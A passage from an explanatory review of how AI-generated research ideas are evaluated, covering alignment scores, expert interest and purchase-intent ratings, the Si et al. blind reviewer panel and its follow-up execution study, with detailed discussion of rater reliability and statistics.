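The idea about medicine labels may be the best of the three, since a misread label could do more harm than a fall. It adds nothing to the score because the authors hadn't thought of it. A model that proposed only ideas like this would score 0, the same as a model that proposed research on an unrelated topic such as hospital parking. A model gets a perfect score by proposing what the authors have already published. Kumar and colleagues take high alignment as a sign that ideas are relevant and novel, but the best-matching ideas are novel only in the sense that they are missing from the text the model was given, and they are the least novel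 to anyone who has read the whole paper.

They were aware that a model might think of something the authors had not, which is why they divide by the number of the authors' ideas and not the model's. Extra ideas then do not lower the score. A side effect is that repetition could raise it, because three versions of the nursing-home trial would earn 2.7 / 2 = 1.35. (The published formula uses one symbol for both counts, so it is unclear what happens when they differ.)

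Three experts examined 15 papers to find out why some scores were low. Some low-scoring ideas were generic, such as trying a few more methods of explaining a model's output, but others were good ideas that the authors had left out. For a paper on detecting contradictions between peer reviewers, GPT-4 proposed studying whether such contradictions affect editors' decisions, which Kumar and colleagues call a strong and novel problem.

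GPT-4 and Claude 2 also had nearly equal alignment scores in computer science, although the authors found GPT-4's ideas relevant more often. The two comparisons used different papers and slightly different prompts, so they only suggest that the score missed a difference in relevance. GPT-4's ideas of 20 to 40 words scored higher than shorter or longer ones, so a developer could raise the score by adjusting the length of ideas without improving them.

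### Asking the researcher who would do the work

An idea can fit a paper well but not interest the paper's author, who may have moved on to something else. Ni, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personalized Auto-Research* that even novelty and feasibility depend on the researcher, because researchers differ in what they have already done.

*Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024; final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026) reports the largest test of personalized ideas. Its system, SciMuse, looks up the recent papers of two researchers and has GPT-4 propose a joint project. One of the two then rates the proposal without learning who the other is. The raters were 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society, nearly all of them natural scientists. Each received 48 proposals,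 and they returned 4,451 ratings in total on a scale from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting").

The average rating was 2.40. The most common rating was 1, given to 37% of the proposals, while 25% got a 4 or 5. These results look much worse than GPT-4's 93% for relevance, but the question was much harder. A group leader could agree that a project belongs to their field and still not want to think about it further. Gu and Krenn treat interest as an early sign that an idea deserves more thought, separate from novelty, importance and feasibility, so an interesting idea may still be impractical.

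Only one group leader rated each proposal, so inter-rater agreement can't be calculated. It would be hard to interpret anyway, because a second group leader would be judging the proposal against different interests. Test-retest reliability would make sense, but Gu and Krenn did not measure it. Judging by how much the Duke scientists' scores changed within a few weeks, many of these ratings would probably change too.

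Gu and Krenn hoped to improve the proposals with a knowledge graph of 123,128 scientific concepts, linked when they appear together in a paper. For a third of the proposals, they gave GPT-4 a pair of concepts that a separate model predicted would attract many citations. For another third they gave it a random pair, and for the rest only the titles of the researchers' papers. The shares of proposals rated 4 or 5 were 23%, 25% and 26% respectively, so the graph did not help, and choosing concepts for their predicted citations may have done slight harm.

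Interest did vary with some features of the graph. Proposals got lower ratings if they were built on popular, well-connected concepts or paired the rater with someone from a distant field. Distance between fields had the strongest relationship with interest. Gu and Krenn sorted 2,996 proposals by distance and averaged the ratings in 50 groups of about 60. A line fitted to these averages explained 73% of the variation between them. Averaging removes most of the noise, however, and for individual proposals the rank correlation was only −0.22.

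The study can't show that scientists dislike interdisciplinary projects. The rater was always one of the two researchers, so a distant partner also meant a project further from the rater's own work. People may prefer ideas close to what they already do, in which case their interest ratings would partly measure relevance to their own work. Gu and Krenn acknowledge this and suggest having outsiders rate the proposals. That could separate the two explanations, but outsiders' ratings wouldn't show whether a project suits the person who would have to do it.

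Gu and Krenn also tried to predict which proposals would get a high-interest rating of 4 or 5. A small neural network that used only graph features ranked a randomly chosen high-interest proposal above a randomly chosen low-interest one 63% of the time (chance is 50%). GPT-4o, which compared proposals in pairs using some information about the rater's work, did so 67% of the time. About half of the proposals in the network's top five were high-interest, roughly twice the overall share. Some of the network's accuracy may come from recognizing generous raters, because its training and test data could both include proposals for the same person.

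That is good enough to draw up a reading list, but not to discard the rest unread. An earlier version, *Generation and Human-Expert Evaluation of Interesting Research Ideas Using Knowledge Graphs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024), described the prediction as having "high precision". The final version calls the signal weak but not negligible, which seems right.

A low average rating could mean that the model is poor or that the raters are hard to interest. To check, Gu and Krenn had seven experienced PhD students write 148 proposals from the same kind of material, with ten minutes for each and no internet. Six group leaders in physics-related fields gave a 4 or 5 to 29% of the students' proposals, compared with 25% of GPT-4's and 33% of those by the much newer GPT-5.2. With so few raters, the differences could easily be chance. But if only about three in ten of the students' proposals scored that high,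 the low ratings must be partly due to the raters or the task.

### Turning purchase intent into a score

A possible buyer is the natural judge of a new product. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas that MBA students wrote in 2021, before chatbots were common, with 200 by GPT-4. All were for physical products that college students could buy for $50 or less. One of the human ideas was a high-heeled shoe whose heel folds down for walking.

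About 20 college-age Americans rated each idea by choosing "definitely would not purchase" (scored as 0), "probably would not" (0.25), "might or might not" (0.50), "probably would" (0.75) or "definitely would" (1). The idea's score was the average. Suppose that, for the shoe, 2 people answer "definitely would", 5 "probably would", 6 "might or might not", 4 "probably would not" and 3 "definitely would not". The score is (2 + 3.75 + 3 + 1 + 0) / 20, or about 49%.

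Terwiesch and colleagues call this a purchase probability, but 49% of students probably wouldn't buy the shoe, because people who say they would definitely buy something often don't. As with other ordinal scores, the choice of weights can also change which idea ranks highest. If ten people would definitely buy a product and ten definitely would not, it scores 50%, the same as a product that all twenty might or might not buy, though a company would usually prefer the first. If only "definitely would" counted, at half weight, the scores would be 25% and 0%. The main comparison between students and GPT-4 held up when Terwiesch and colleagues tried another set of weights, though individual ideas may have changed rank.

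The students' ideas averaged 40.4%. GPT-4's averaged 46.4% when it got the same instructions as the students, and 49.3% when it also saw six successful ideas from earlier classes. An earlier version of the study, *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen*, gives nearly the same figures. Of the 40 highest-scoring ideas, 35 were GPT-4's. Terwiesch and colleagues care most about this result, because a company develops only its best ideas and can discard the rest without loss.

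GPT-4's writing style explains little of the 6-to-9-point gap between its product ideas and the MBA students'. Style could have mattered more, since the Duke scientists' overall scores followed clarity almost as closely as anything else. To test its effect, Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite all 200 human ideas in its own style and showed both versions to new raters, none of whom saw the same idea twice. Rewriting raised the average by only 0.9 points, and the confidence interval excludes a gain of more than 2.3. The MBA students may have been unusually good at pitching, however, and rewriting could do more for other people's ideas.

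Different people rated the two versions, so this check also gives a rough idea of how reliable the scores are. The correlation between the versions was 0.53. If each version had about 20 raters, as in the main comparison, the Spearman–Brown formula implies a reliability of only about 0.05 for a single rater, far below that of the Norwegian grant reviewers. The true value may be somewhat higher, because rewriting could have changed some of the ideas. Even careful raters can disagree because their needs differ. Someone who never wears high heels, for example, has no use for a folding heel, however clever it is. These studies therefore measure relevance to a market rather than to an individual customer, and estimating it takes many customers.

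This kind of noise averages out over 200 ideas, but it can still distort the score of any one idea. With a reliability of 0.53, we should expect an idea that scores 20 points above average to score only about 11 points above average with a new panel. A company that wants the single best product would therefore benefit from retesting the leading ideas.

### Buying and novelty

Terwiesch and colleagues asked another panel to rate how novel each idea was "relative to other products you have seen", from "not at all" (0) to "extremely" (1). GPT-4's ideas did better than the students' on purchase intent but slightly worse on novelty, averaging between 0.36 and 0.37 compared with the students' 0.41.

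Across all 400 ideas, the correlation between novelty and purchase intent was −0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.02. Noise in the ratings is unlikely to have masked a strong relationship. If both ratings had a reliability of 0.53, the true correlation would still be only about −0.15 by the formula Ellis gives. Different people rated the two qualities, so a halo effect could not have distorted the comparison. How novel a product seems barely predicts whether students would buy it, so neither rating can replace the other.

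Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2023), in *The Crowdless Future?*, found a similar trade-off for business ideas that reduce waste by reusing materials. They recruited 300 people online to rate 54 human ideas from a public contest and 180 ideas from GPT-4. Raters judged how different each idea was from existing solutions (novelty), how much it would benefit the planet and how much financial value it could create for businesses. An idea's "value" was the average of the last two ratings. GPT-4's ideas scored 0.18 points higher on value, and the human ideas scored 0.12 points higher on novelty.

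The evidence for the value gap is stronger than the evidence for the novelty gap. When Boussioux and colleagues compared the ideas' average scores, P was below 0.001 for value but 0.116 for novelty. Their more elaborate model also gives P below 0.001 for novelty, but it allows for differences between raters and between batches of ideas, not between individual ideas, so 17 ratings of one idea can count as evidence about 17 ideas. Telling GPT-4 to make each new idea different from the last raised its novelty score by 0.17 points, almost to the human level, with no loss of value.

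"Value for businesses" is also a vaguer target than a student with $50. The raters were not choosing ideas for their own businesses, and they were screened only lightly, for interest and for either work experience or basic knowledge. Boussioux and colleagues paid them an extra dollar whenever their overall quality rating matched the most common one for that idea. This encourages care, but also guessing what others will say, and a rater who saw unusual promise in an idea would lose the dollar by saying so. Even so, the average bonus was $6.43 for 13 ideas, so raters matched the most common answer only about half the time.

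### When nearly every idea is relevant

A language model that has just read a paper rarely strays from its topic. If raters only have to confirm that an idea is on topic, most ideas pass and the ratings do little to distinguish them. Of the GPT-4 ideas that Kumar and colleagues collected, 93% were relevant. If two of these are picked at random, the chance that one is relevant and the other is not is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07, or about 13%. The relevance ratings give no reason to prefer either idea in the other 87% of pairs. For SciMuse, splitting proposals into those rated 4 or 5 and the rest distinguishes about 37% of pairs, and the full five-point scale distinguishes more.

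Ratings on more detailed scales can bunch in the same way. In *HypER* (Vasu, Basu and colleagues, 2025), ten medical experts rated hypotheses from a small language model on five-point scales. The average was 3.9 for whether the research idea followed from the model's stated reasoning and 4.22 for feasibility. The feasibility ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, so they were probably mostly 5s with a few very low scores. Ratings like these are useful for spotting the failures but not for ranking the rest.

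Averages can also bunch in the middle of a scale. In the study by Boussioux and colleagues, the average value scores of GPT-4's ideas had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points. If individual ratings of the same idea have a standard deviation of about one point (a reasonable guess), chance alone would give averages of 17 ratings a standard deviation of about 0.24. The raters may have seen no difference in value among GPT-4's ideas.

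Relevance ratings that cluster near the top of the scale can still identify off-topic ideas or show that one model goes off topic more often than another. They show improvement poorly, because a model that starts at 93% has little room to rise. When Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 summaries of 20 related papers along with the original paper, the share of ideas rated "not novel" fell by half, while relevance hardly changed. To rank ideas that are all on topic, raters need a question they would answer "no" for most ideas, such as whether they would pay for the product or spend a month on the project.

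## A blind panel of language-technology researchers rates novelty and feasibility

If a study fixes the topic in advance, raters can set relevance aside and concentrate on other criteria. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) fixed the topic when it compared an LLM's research proposals with those of researchers in the same field. The study is best known for finding that reviewers rated the LLM's ideas as more novel. Its data also show that two or three expert ratings reveal little about a single idea, even in a carefully designed study.

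All the proposals came from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with language. They were about prompting, which means getting better answers from an LLM by changing its instructions instead of retraining it. Forty-nine researchers wrote one proposal each. A system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated thousands of short ideas per topic, expanded the distinct ones into full proposals and ranked them. Si and colleagues took 49 of the highest-ranked proposals. The first author also picked 49 by hand from the system's output, to see how good its ideas would look if they were selected better. Of these, 17 or 18 (the paper gives both numbers) were also in the system-ranked set.

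Seventy-nine researchers then reviewed the proposals without knowing who or what had written them. They wrote 298 reviews, two to four for each proposal. Twenty-four had also written a proposal, but nobody reviewed their own.

### Making the proposals look alike

Reviewers may prefer one set of proposals because of its topics, its level of detail or its prose, so Si and colleagues tried to equalize all three.

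The study covered seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving computer code. Each writer picked one, and the LLM generated a proposal on the same topic. Both sets therefore had eleven proposals on factual accuracy, ten on multilingual tasks, four on mathematics, and so on. Without this matching, the LLM's proposals might have been mostly on safe topics that reviewers find dull, and the scores would have partly reflected the choice of topic.

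The researchers and the LLM also followed the same template, with a problem statement, motivation, method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and fallback plan. The shared template matters most for feasibility, which is hard to judge if a proposal leaves out the experiments.

Finally, an LLM rewrote every proposal in the same style, with instructions not to change the content, and the first author checked that no content was lost from the human proposals. In a small test, experts distinguished the AI ideas from the human ones with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

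The AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ones. The rewriting LLM was also instructed not to rename any methods, and the system tended to produce grand names, such as "Quantum Superposition Prompting" and "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" in its raw ideas. A reviewer could easily give a familiar method a higher novelty score because its name is unfamiliar, and the study could not measure how often this happened.

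The reviewers were mostly PhD students (63 of 79), and 72 had already reviewed for a major AI conference or journal. They chose their preferred topics, promised not to use AI tools, and earned $25 per review. A review took 32 minutes on average. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to an existing paper to show why an idea was not new.

### What the numbers on the form meant

Reviewers gave scores from 1 to 10 for novelty, feasibility, expected effectiveness, excitement and overall quality, with a written reason for each. The table shows the form's descriptions of the novelty and feasibility scores, most of them shortened. Scores of 2, 4, 7 and 9 had no description.

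| Score | Novelty | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many existing ideas are the same | Makes no sense, or the experiments could not work |
| 3 | "you can find very similar ideas" | Has flaws, or needs more than any academic lab has |
| 5 | Differs, but "not enough to turn into a new paper" | Probably possible, with careful planning and some changes |
| 6 | Differs, "probably enough to turn into a new paper" | Possible with reasonable planning |
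| 8 | "major differences from all existing ideas" | Straightforward |
| 10 | Very different in an interesting and clever way | A few days' work without advanced skills |

The step from 5 to 6 on the novelty scale separates ideas that could become a paper from those that could not. No other single step marks as large a difference, so the scale is ordinal, though Si and colleagues average its scores, as most researchers do. A 10 also requires cleverness, as does the top originality score on Dean and colleagues' scale. Many studies leave open what counts as already existing, but this form required reviewers to consider every paper that had appeared online before July 2024.

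Reviewers rated feasibility by imagining a typical computer science PhD student carrying out the idea in one to two months, with plenty of paid access to commercial LLMs but little computing hardware. A feasibility score of 8 therefore does not indicate whether a hospital or a company could carry out the idea.

### Three ways to count the same reviews

The human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty and the AI ideas 5.64. The human ideas scored slightly higher for feasibility, at 6.61 against 6.34. The hand-picked AI ideas scored 5.81 for novelty and 6.44 for feasibility.

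Whether chance could explain such gaps depends on how many independent pieces of evidence there are. Reviews of the same idea are not independent, so the simplest count, one per review, overstates the evidence. It gives 119 for the human ideas and 109 for the AI ideas, but one brilliant AI idea with four reviewers would count four times.

Si and colleagues therefore ran a second test on each idea's average score, so that every idea counted once. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of the field, reports this version. Generous reviewers may by chance have received more of the AI ideas, and the second test does not correct for that.

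The third test treated each reviewer as one data point. Si and colleagues subtracted each reviewer's average score for human ideas from their average for AI ideas. A generous reviewer who gives 8 to the AI ideas and 7 to the human ones contributes +1, as does a harsh one who gives 4 and 3. This removes differences in leniency, but it again counts two reviewers of the same brilliant idea as separate evidence.

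Each test solves one problem but leaves another, so Si and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for differences between ideas, reviewers and topics at once. In the table, a positive gap means the AI ideas scored higher.

| One data point is | Novelty gap | P value | Feasibility gap | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A review | +0.80 | below 0.01 | −0.27 | 1.00 |
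| An idea | +0.76 | 0.03 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| A reviewer | +0.94 | below 0.01 | −0.29 | 0.36 |
| (Mixed-effects model) | +0.76 | 0.02 | −0.30 | 0.31 |

The novelty gap was statistically significant in every test, though its size is uncertain. The standard error in the mixed-effects model is 0.33, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.4 points. The AI ideas also scored higher on excitement. That gap was significant when reviews or reviewers were the data points (P = 0.04 and 0.01) but not when ideas were (P = 0.08).

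For feasibility, the interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.3. The paper describes the AI ideas as "slightly weaker" in one place and "comparable" in another. The interval is consistent with both descriptions, and also with the AI ideas scoring almost a full point lower.

### How often the reviewers agreed

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split each proposal's reviewers into two halves. They used the first half's scores to find the top and bottom quarter of all proposals, and then checked whether the second half also placed those proposals at the right end. They repeated this with 20 random splits. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. The test is also a fairly easy one, because it skips the middling proposals. Of every 100 that one half considered among the best or worst, the other half put about 44 at the wrong end. (The LLM judges they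 tried did even worse.)

Si and colleagues compare this with two figures for finished papers at large machine-learning conferences. The first is 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021, where two committees independently judged the same submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers and that a rerun would change about half the list of accepted papers. The 66% comes from *The AI Scientist* (2024), which describes a system for automating research. It is the average of two rates in that paper's table, which imply that the second committee also rejected 83% of the papers the first rejected but accepted only 48% of those the first accepted.

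This measure differs slightly from the one Si and colleagues used for ideas. The committees had to decide on borderline papers too, which makes agreement harder, but each combined several reviews, which makes it easier.

The second figure, 71.9%, is a fairer comparison because Si and colleagues calculated it with their own measure, from about 1,200 submissions to ICLR 2024. They attribute the gap mostly to the proposals' lack of results, which makes judging them more subjective. That is probably part of the reason, but ICLR reviewers may also agree more partly because they can read one another's reviews and change their scores. The submissions may also have differed more in quality than the 147 proposals on seven related topics, and reviewers agree less when the things they rate are alike.

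Si and colleagues did not use Krippendorff's alpha because few reviewers had scored the same proposals. But alpha allows for missing ratings, and *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) later reported it for the novelty scores of the 49 human ideas and the system's 49 top-ranked ideas. Alpha was 0.26 with the scores treated as interval data and 0.24 with them treated as ordinal, far below 0.67, the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Two reviewers of the same idea differed by 1.8 points on average. The spread of the scores implies that this difference would have been about 2 points if the scores had nothing to do with the idea.

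The reviewers' written reasons explain some of their disagreement. One proposal had an LLM break a question into smaller questions and search for documents on each. Its three reviewers gave it 1, 6 and 5 for novelty. The first had found a nearly identical paper from the same year. The second wrote that both halves of the method were well studied but knew of no work that combined them, and the third considered it a specialized version of a known technique. If the first reviewer was right, the other two gave higher scores because they had missed a paper, not because they had different tastes.

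Reviewers gave the same proposal 8, 10 and 5 for feasibility. The reviewer who gave the 5 worried that the method would struggle if the smaller questions depended on one another. That is mainly a doubt about whether the method would work, which the form covered under expected effectiveness. Even with anchors, reviewers can enter the same worry under different criteria.

### How many reviewers one idea needs

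In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same 98 ideas to estimate how closely an LLM judge could be expected to match the panel. Of these, 67 had two ratings, 30 had three and one had four. Yu and colleagues randomly split each idea's ratings into two halves 2,000 times, each time correlating the rankings from the two halves. The average correlation was 0.262 for novelty and 0.123 for feasibility.

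Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to these gives estimates for both halves together of 0.415 for novelty and 0.219 for feasibility. The 95% confidence intervals are very wide (0.113 to 0.605 for novelty and −0.172 to 0.472 for feasibility). Yu and colleagues warn that the estimates are approximate, because they applied the formula to rank correlations and the halves can be unequal.

The formula can also be turned around to estimate how many reviewers an idea would need. This is a rough calculation that neither team made. If r is the reliability of one reviewer and R is the target, then

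number of reviewers = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

Since most halves contained one reviewer, we can treat the split-half correlation as r. A reliability of 0.8 would then require 0.8 × 0.738 / (0.262 × 0.2), or about 12 reviewers, for novelty and about 29 for feasibility. The true numbers may be somewhat higher because nearly a third of the ideas had two reviewers in one half. The confidence interval for novelty runs from 6 to 63 reviewers. For feasibility, it starts at 9 and has no upper limit, because the data do not exclude a reliability of zero.

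At the panel's rates, 12 reviews would cost $300, the same amount Si and colleagues paid a writer for a proposal. Scoring one idea's novelty reliably could also take longer than coming up with it, since the reviews would take more than six hours and the writers spent an average of five and a half.

Feasibility may be no harder to rate than novelty. Si and colleagues' mixed-effects model estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the ideas themselves, after allowing for topic and for whether a human or the LLM wrote them. For both criteria, this share is about 14% of the total variation within each set. On that estimate, either criterion would need about 25 reviewers. Novelty probably does better in the split-half analysis partly because that analysis counts the gap between human and AI ideas as a real difference between ideas.

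Extra reviewers do not help if they miss the same earlier paper, as two of the three may have done with the proposal about smaller questions. One reviewer who knows that paper can judge novelty better than many who don't, so reviewers should probably share the papers they find before anyone averages their scores.

Discussion can raise agreement between raters quickly. In *LitPivot* (2026), a study of a tool for developing ideas, two experts rated how well ideas were grounded in the literature. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.389 to 0.804 after three rounds of discussion and guideline changes, which took about 140 minutes in total. But raters who have talked through their differences no longer give independent scores, and an expert who missed the discussion might not agree with them.

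Comparing proposals side by side may also help reviewers agree. In *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation* (Dong, Li and Lin, 2026), three reviewers per group of proposals ranked seven idea-generating methods. Their agreement was 0.69 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 (identical rankings). With three reviewers, that means an average correlation of about 0.54 between any two of them, twice that for novelty in Si and colleagues' panel. Ranking removes differences in leniency, but agreement may also have been higher because the seven methods differed more in quality than the panel's proposals did.

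### Why the averages are more reliable than the scores

Reviewers who disagree about which ideas are novel can still show that one set of ideas is more novel than another, because errors in opposite directions cancel out over enough ratings.

Based on the variances from the mixed-effects model, two ideas from the same set typically differ in true novelty by about 0.9 points. When each idea has two reviews, errors in those reviews typically shift the difference between their scores by about 1.6 points, so the idea with the higher score may well be the less novel one.

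The averages for the 49 human and 49 AI ideas have standard errors of 0.18 and 0.20, so the standard error of their difference is √(0.18² + 0.20²), or 0.27. The observed gap of 0.76 is almost three times that.

The gap between the averages is still a poor guide to individual ideas. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI idea would score higher on novelty than a randomly chosen human idea about 66% of the time. Discarding every human idea because of the averages would therefore lose many of the better ones.

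Averaging reviewers' scores does not remove errors they all share, such as giving an extra half point to proposals that are longer or have grand names. The matched topics, the template and the common style therefore matter as much as the size of the panel.

Later studies have reused the rating form more often than they have recruited a similar panel. Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, adapted the criteria for six experts, who rated proposals from five AI systems on scales from 0 to 5. Each system received six novelty ratings. The top two systems each averaged 4.17 (25 points in total), and the next averaged 3.83 (23 points). A three-point change in one expert's score could reverse that order. The lowest system's average of 2.17 is less likely to be due to chance, but it is based on very few proposals.

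Low agreement among the panel limits how well any automatic judge can match its average scores, but that limit is well above the correlation of 0.37 that *Navigating Ideation Space* reports for its own method on novelty. The paper describes 0.37 as close to the practical limit, arguing that a method can't be expected to agree with an expert more than experts agree with one another. But errors in both experts' scores lower the agreement between them, whereas a perfect judge would add no errors of its own. By the formula that Ellis gives, such a judge would have a correlation of √0.415, or about 0.64, with the panel's averages.

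### Ordinary human ideas in a narrow field

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. In a survey after the study, 37 of the 49 writers said they had thought of their idea on the spot. On average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, which Si and colleagues take to mean that it was about average for them. The question covered only past ideas they had worked on, which they must once have thought worth pursuing. A $1,000 bonus for each of the five best proposals gave them a reason to try hard, but a researcher with a very good idea might prefer to keep it.

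The AI ideas, by contrast, had ranked above many others from the same system. This is a fair comparison for someone deciding whether to ask an LLM or a colleague for an idea this week, because an LLM can generate thousands cheaply. It does not show that LLM ideas are more novel than researchers' best ideas. Most of the writers were also PhD or master's students, so the study provides little evidence about senior scientists.

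Si and colleagues planned to address this by comparing AI ideas with papers accepted at a leading NLP conference later in 2024. They had stored the AI ideas in July, before the conference announced the accepted papers. Accepted papers would be a tougher standard, but the comparison would no longer be between untested ideas, because the papers have been through months of work and peer review.

This objection weakens the claim about humans and LLMs but not the findings about agreement, because the reviewers had to judge the same text whether or not its writer had held back a better idea.

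The narrow choice of topics affects the ratings of both novelty and feasibility. Si and colleagues chose prompting because such projects are cheap enough for researchers to carry out afterwards. Most of the proposals needed little more than access to an LLM, and the system had already filtered out those that required too much labor or hardware. The proposals therefore probably differed little in feasibility, which would make it harder for reviewers to tell them apart. Novelty may have been unusually hard to judge, because prompting was a crowded field in which a relevant paper could be only a few months old.

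Si and colleagues expect their method to work in other fields, even if the results differ. But the rating form would need changes. When Saraogi and colleagues extended the ratings to chemistry, climate science and manufacturing, they still judged feasibility by what a PhD-level researcher could do in one to two months. Climate proposals averaged 2.2 out of 5 for feasibility, while proposals on AI and technology averaged 3.8. The time limit may explain some of that gap, since a good climate project can easily take longer than two months.

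## The same ideas carried out as research projects

Ratings of untested ideas are partly predictions, and the most direct way to check them is to do the research. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using ideas from their own blind panel study. They recruited 43 researchers, who carried out one idea each. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the LLM had written 24.

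The researchers named their preferred topics, and each received a random idea from one of those topics, because they might have picked only the most promising ideas if they had chosen for themselves. They weren't told who or what had written the idea. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each handed in the code and a paper of at least four pages. 58 reviewers then judged the projects blind and wrote 181 reviews, or four to five per project.

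Each project cost about $2,700 in pay ($20 an hour plus a $600 bonus), not counting computing costs and $50 for each review. These costs help explain why such studies are rare.

### Scores before and after

Reviewers scored four criteria on similar forms before and after the ideas were carried out. All scores run from 1 to 10. The meaning of effectiveness had to change between the two stages. Reviewers first predicted how well the method would work, and after the experiments they judged whether it had beaten existing methods.

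| Criterion | Human ideas: before | After | Change | AI ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four criteria, with P values between 0.001 and 0.025. The human ideas serve as a control here, much like the repeated idea in the Duke study. If the second group of reviewers had been harsher, or the second form stricter, the human scores should have dropped too. Of the human scores, only the overall score dropped, probably because reviewers could now mark a project down for weak experiments.

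The human ideas ended up with higher scores on every criterion, but this may be chance. When each review counts as a data point, their lead is significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score (P = 0.01 for each, in a one-sided test for lower AI scores). When each idea counts as one data point, which is again the safer analysis, no difference is significant (P = 0.175 to 0.586).

Neither group did well. On the second form, a 5 for effectiveness means mixed results against existing methods, and an overall 4 means rejection from a major AI conference. The study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

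### Were the AI ideas lucky the first time?

A group of ideas that happened to get generous reviewers the first time will usually score lower the second time. This effect, called regression to the mean, could explain some of the fall in scores.

The 24 AI ideas started with unusually high scores, although nobody selected them for that. Their expected effectiveness averaged 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for both the system-ranked and the hand-picked sets of AI ideas in the original panel study, so it hardly matters which set the 24 came from.

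Si and colleagues do not correct for this. A rough correction is to assume that the whole excess of 0.5 points was luck. The fair starting score is then 5.5, and the fall to 4.1 is about 1.4 points instead of 1.9, so luck would account for roughly a quarter of the fall in effectiveness. Luck's share may be smaller, because some of the 24 ideas may really have been better than the average AI idea.

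It explains even less of the fall in novelty. The executed AI ideas started at 5.78, between the averages of the two original sets (5.64 and 5.81), so their starting score was not obviously inflated.

However, the correction covers only one side of the comparison. If the executed human ideas had first been rated too low by chance, their steady scores would mask a small decline, and the contrast between the two groups would shrink further.

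### Could the ratings pick the winners?

Raters might overestimate every AI idea by two points and still put the ideas in the right order. A laboratory choosing among them would not mind, since it needs only the order. The correlations between scores before and after execution test this within each group:

| Criterion | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
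| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

These are close to what random numbers would produce. Expected effectiveness, the rating that most directly forecasts a result, had almost no relationship with measured effectiveness among the human ideas and only a weak one among the AI ideas.

The correlations are imprecise because there are so few ideas. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the AI ideas' correlation of 0.17 is −0.25 to 0.54. The interval for the excitement correlation of −0.32 also includes zero (−0.64 to 0.10), so it doesn't establish that reviewers were more excited by ideas that did worse when carried out.

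Noise in the first ratings also limits the correlations, to about 0.64 at most for novelty. A much larger panel might have predicted the outcomes better. Ratings from two or three reviewers per idea, more than many studies use, gave little help in choosing between ideas.

### What reviewers overlooked on paper

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' written comments at both stages by subject. Before execution, reviewers often judged how good the paper would be assuming the method worked, so a high score was little evidence that it would work. One reviewer found an AI idea exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Another called the outcome of a different idea "pretty hard to predict".

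After execution, almost every reviewer discussed the results. The AI idea "Empathetic Cascading Networks" received a low overall score because it did hardly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also began to notice weak comparison methods, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements, which they had almost never mentioned when they saw only the proposal. Most proposals had included an experiment plan, so reviewers could have found some of these faults before execution.

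Some ideas lost other strengths when researchers carried them out. One AI-generated idea, about adapting answers to different cultures, included having native speakers rate the output, and a reviewer of the proposal thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out replaced the native speakers with an LLM judge to save time and money. A reviewer of the finished paper complained that nobody had checked the output by hand.

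Six AI ideas and no human ideas lost their planned human evaluations in this way. These six do not explain the gap, because the AI ideas' scores fell slightly further on every criterion when they were excluded.

One project went against the trend. It tested a human idea for making an LLM behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge, using several copies of the model to screen questions and answers. Reviewers gave the idea 4.0 for expected effectiveness. In the experiments, accuracy on questions about dangerous biology fell from 70.9% to 26.3%, about what random guessing among four answers would give, while accuracy on general questions fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%. The second group of reviewers gave it 7.0.

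One AI-generated idea for summarizing long documents had the model repeatedly discard the least important passages. Its score barely changed after it was carried out, from 5.0 to 4.8. The summaries were about as good as those the model wrote from the whole document, so the middling initial score was accurate.

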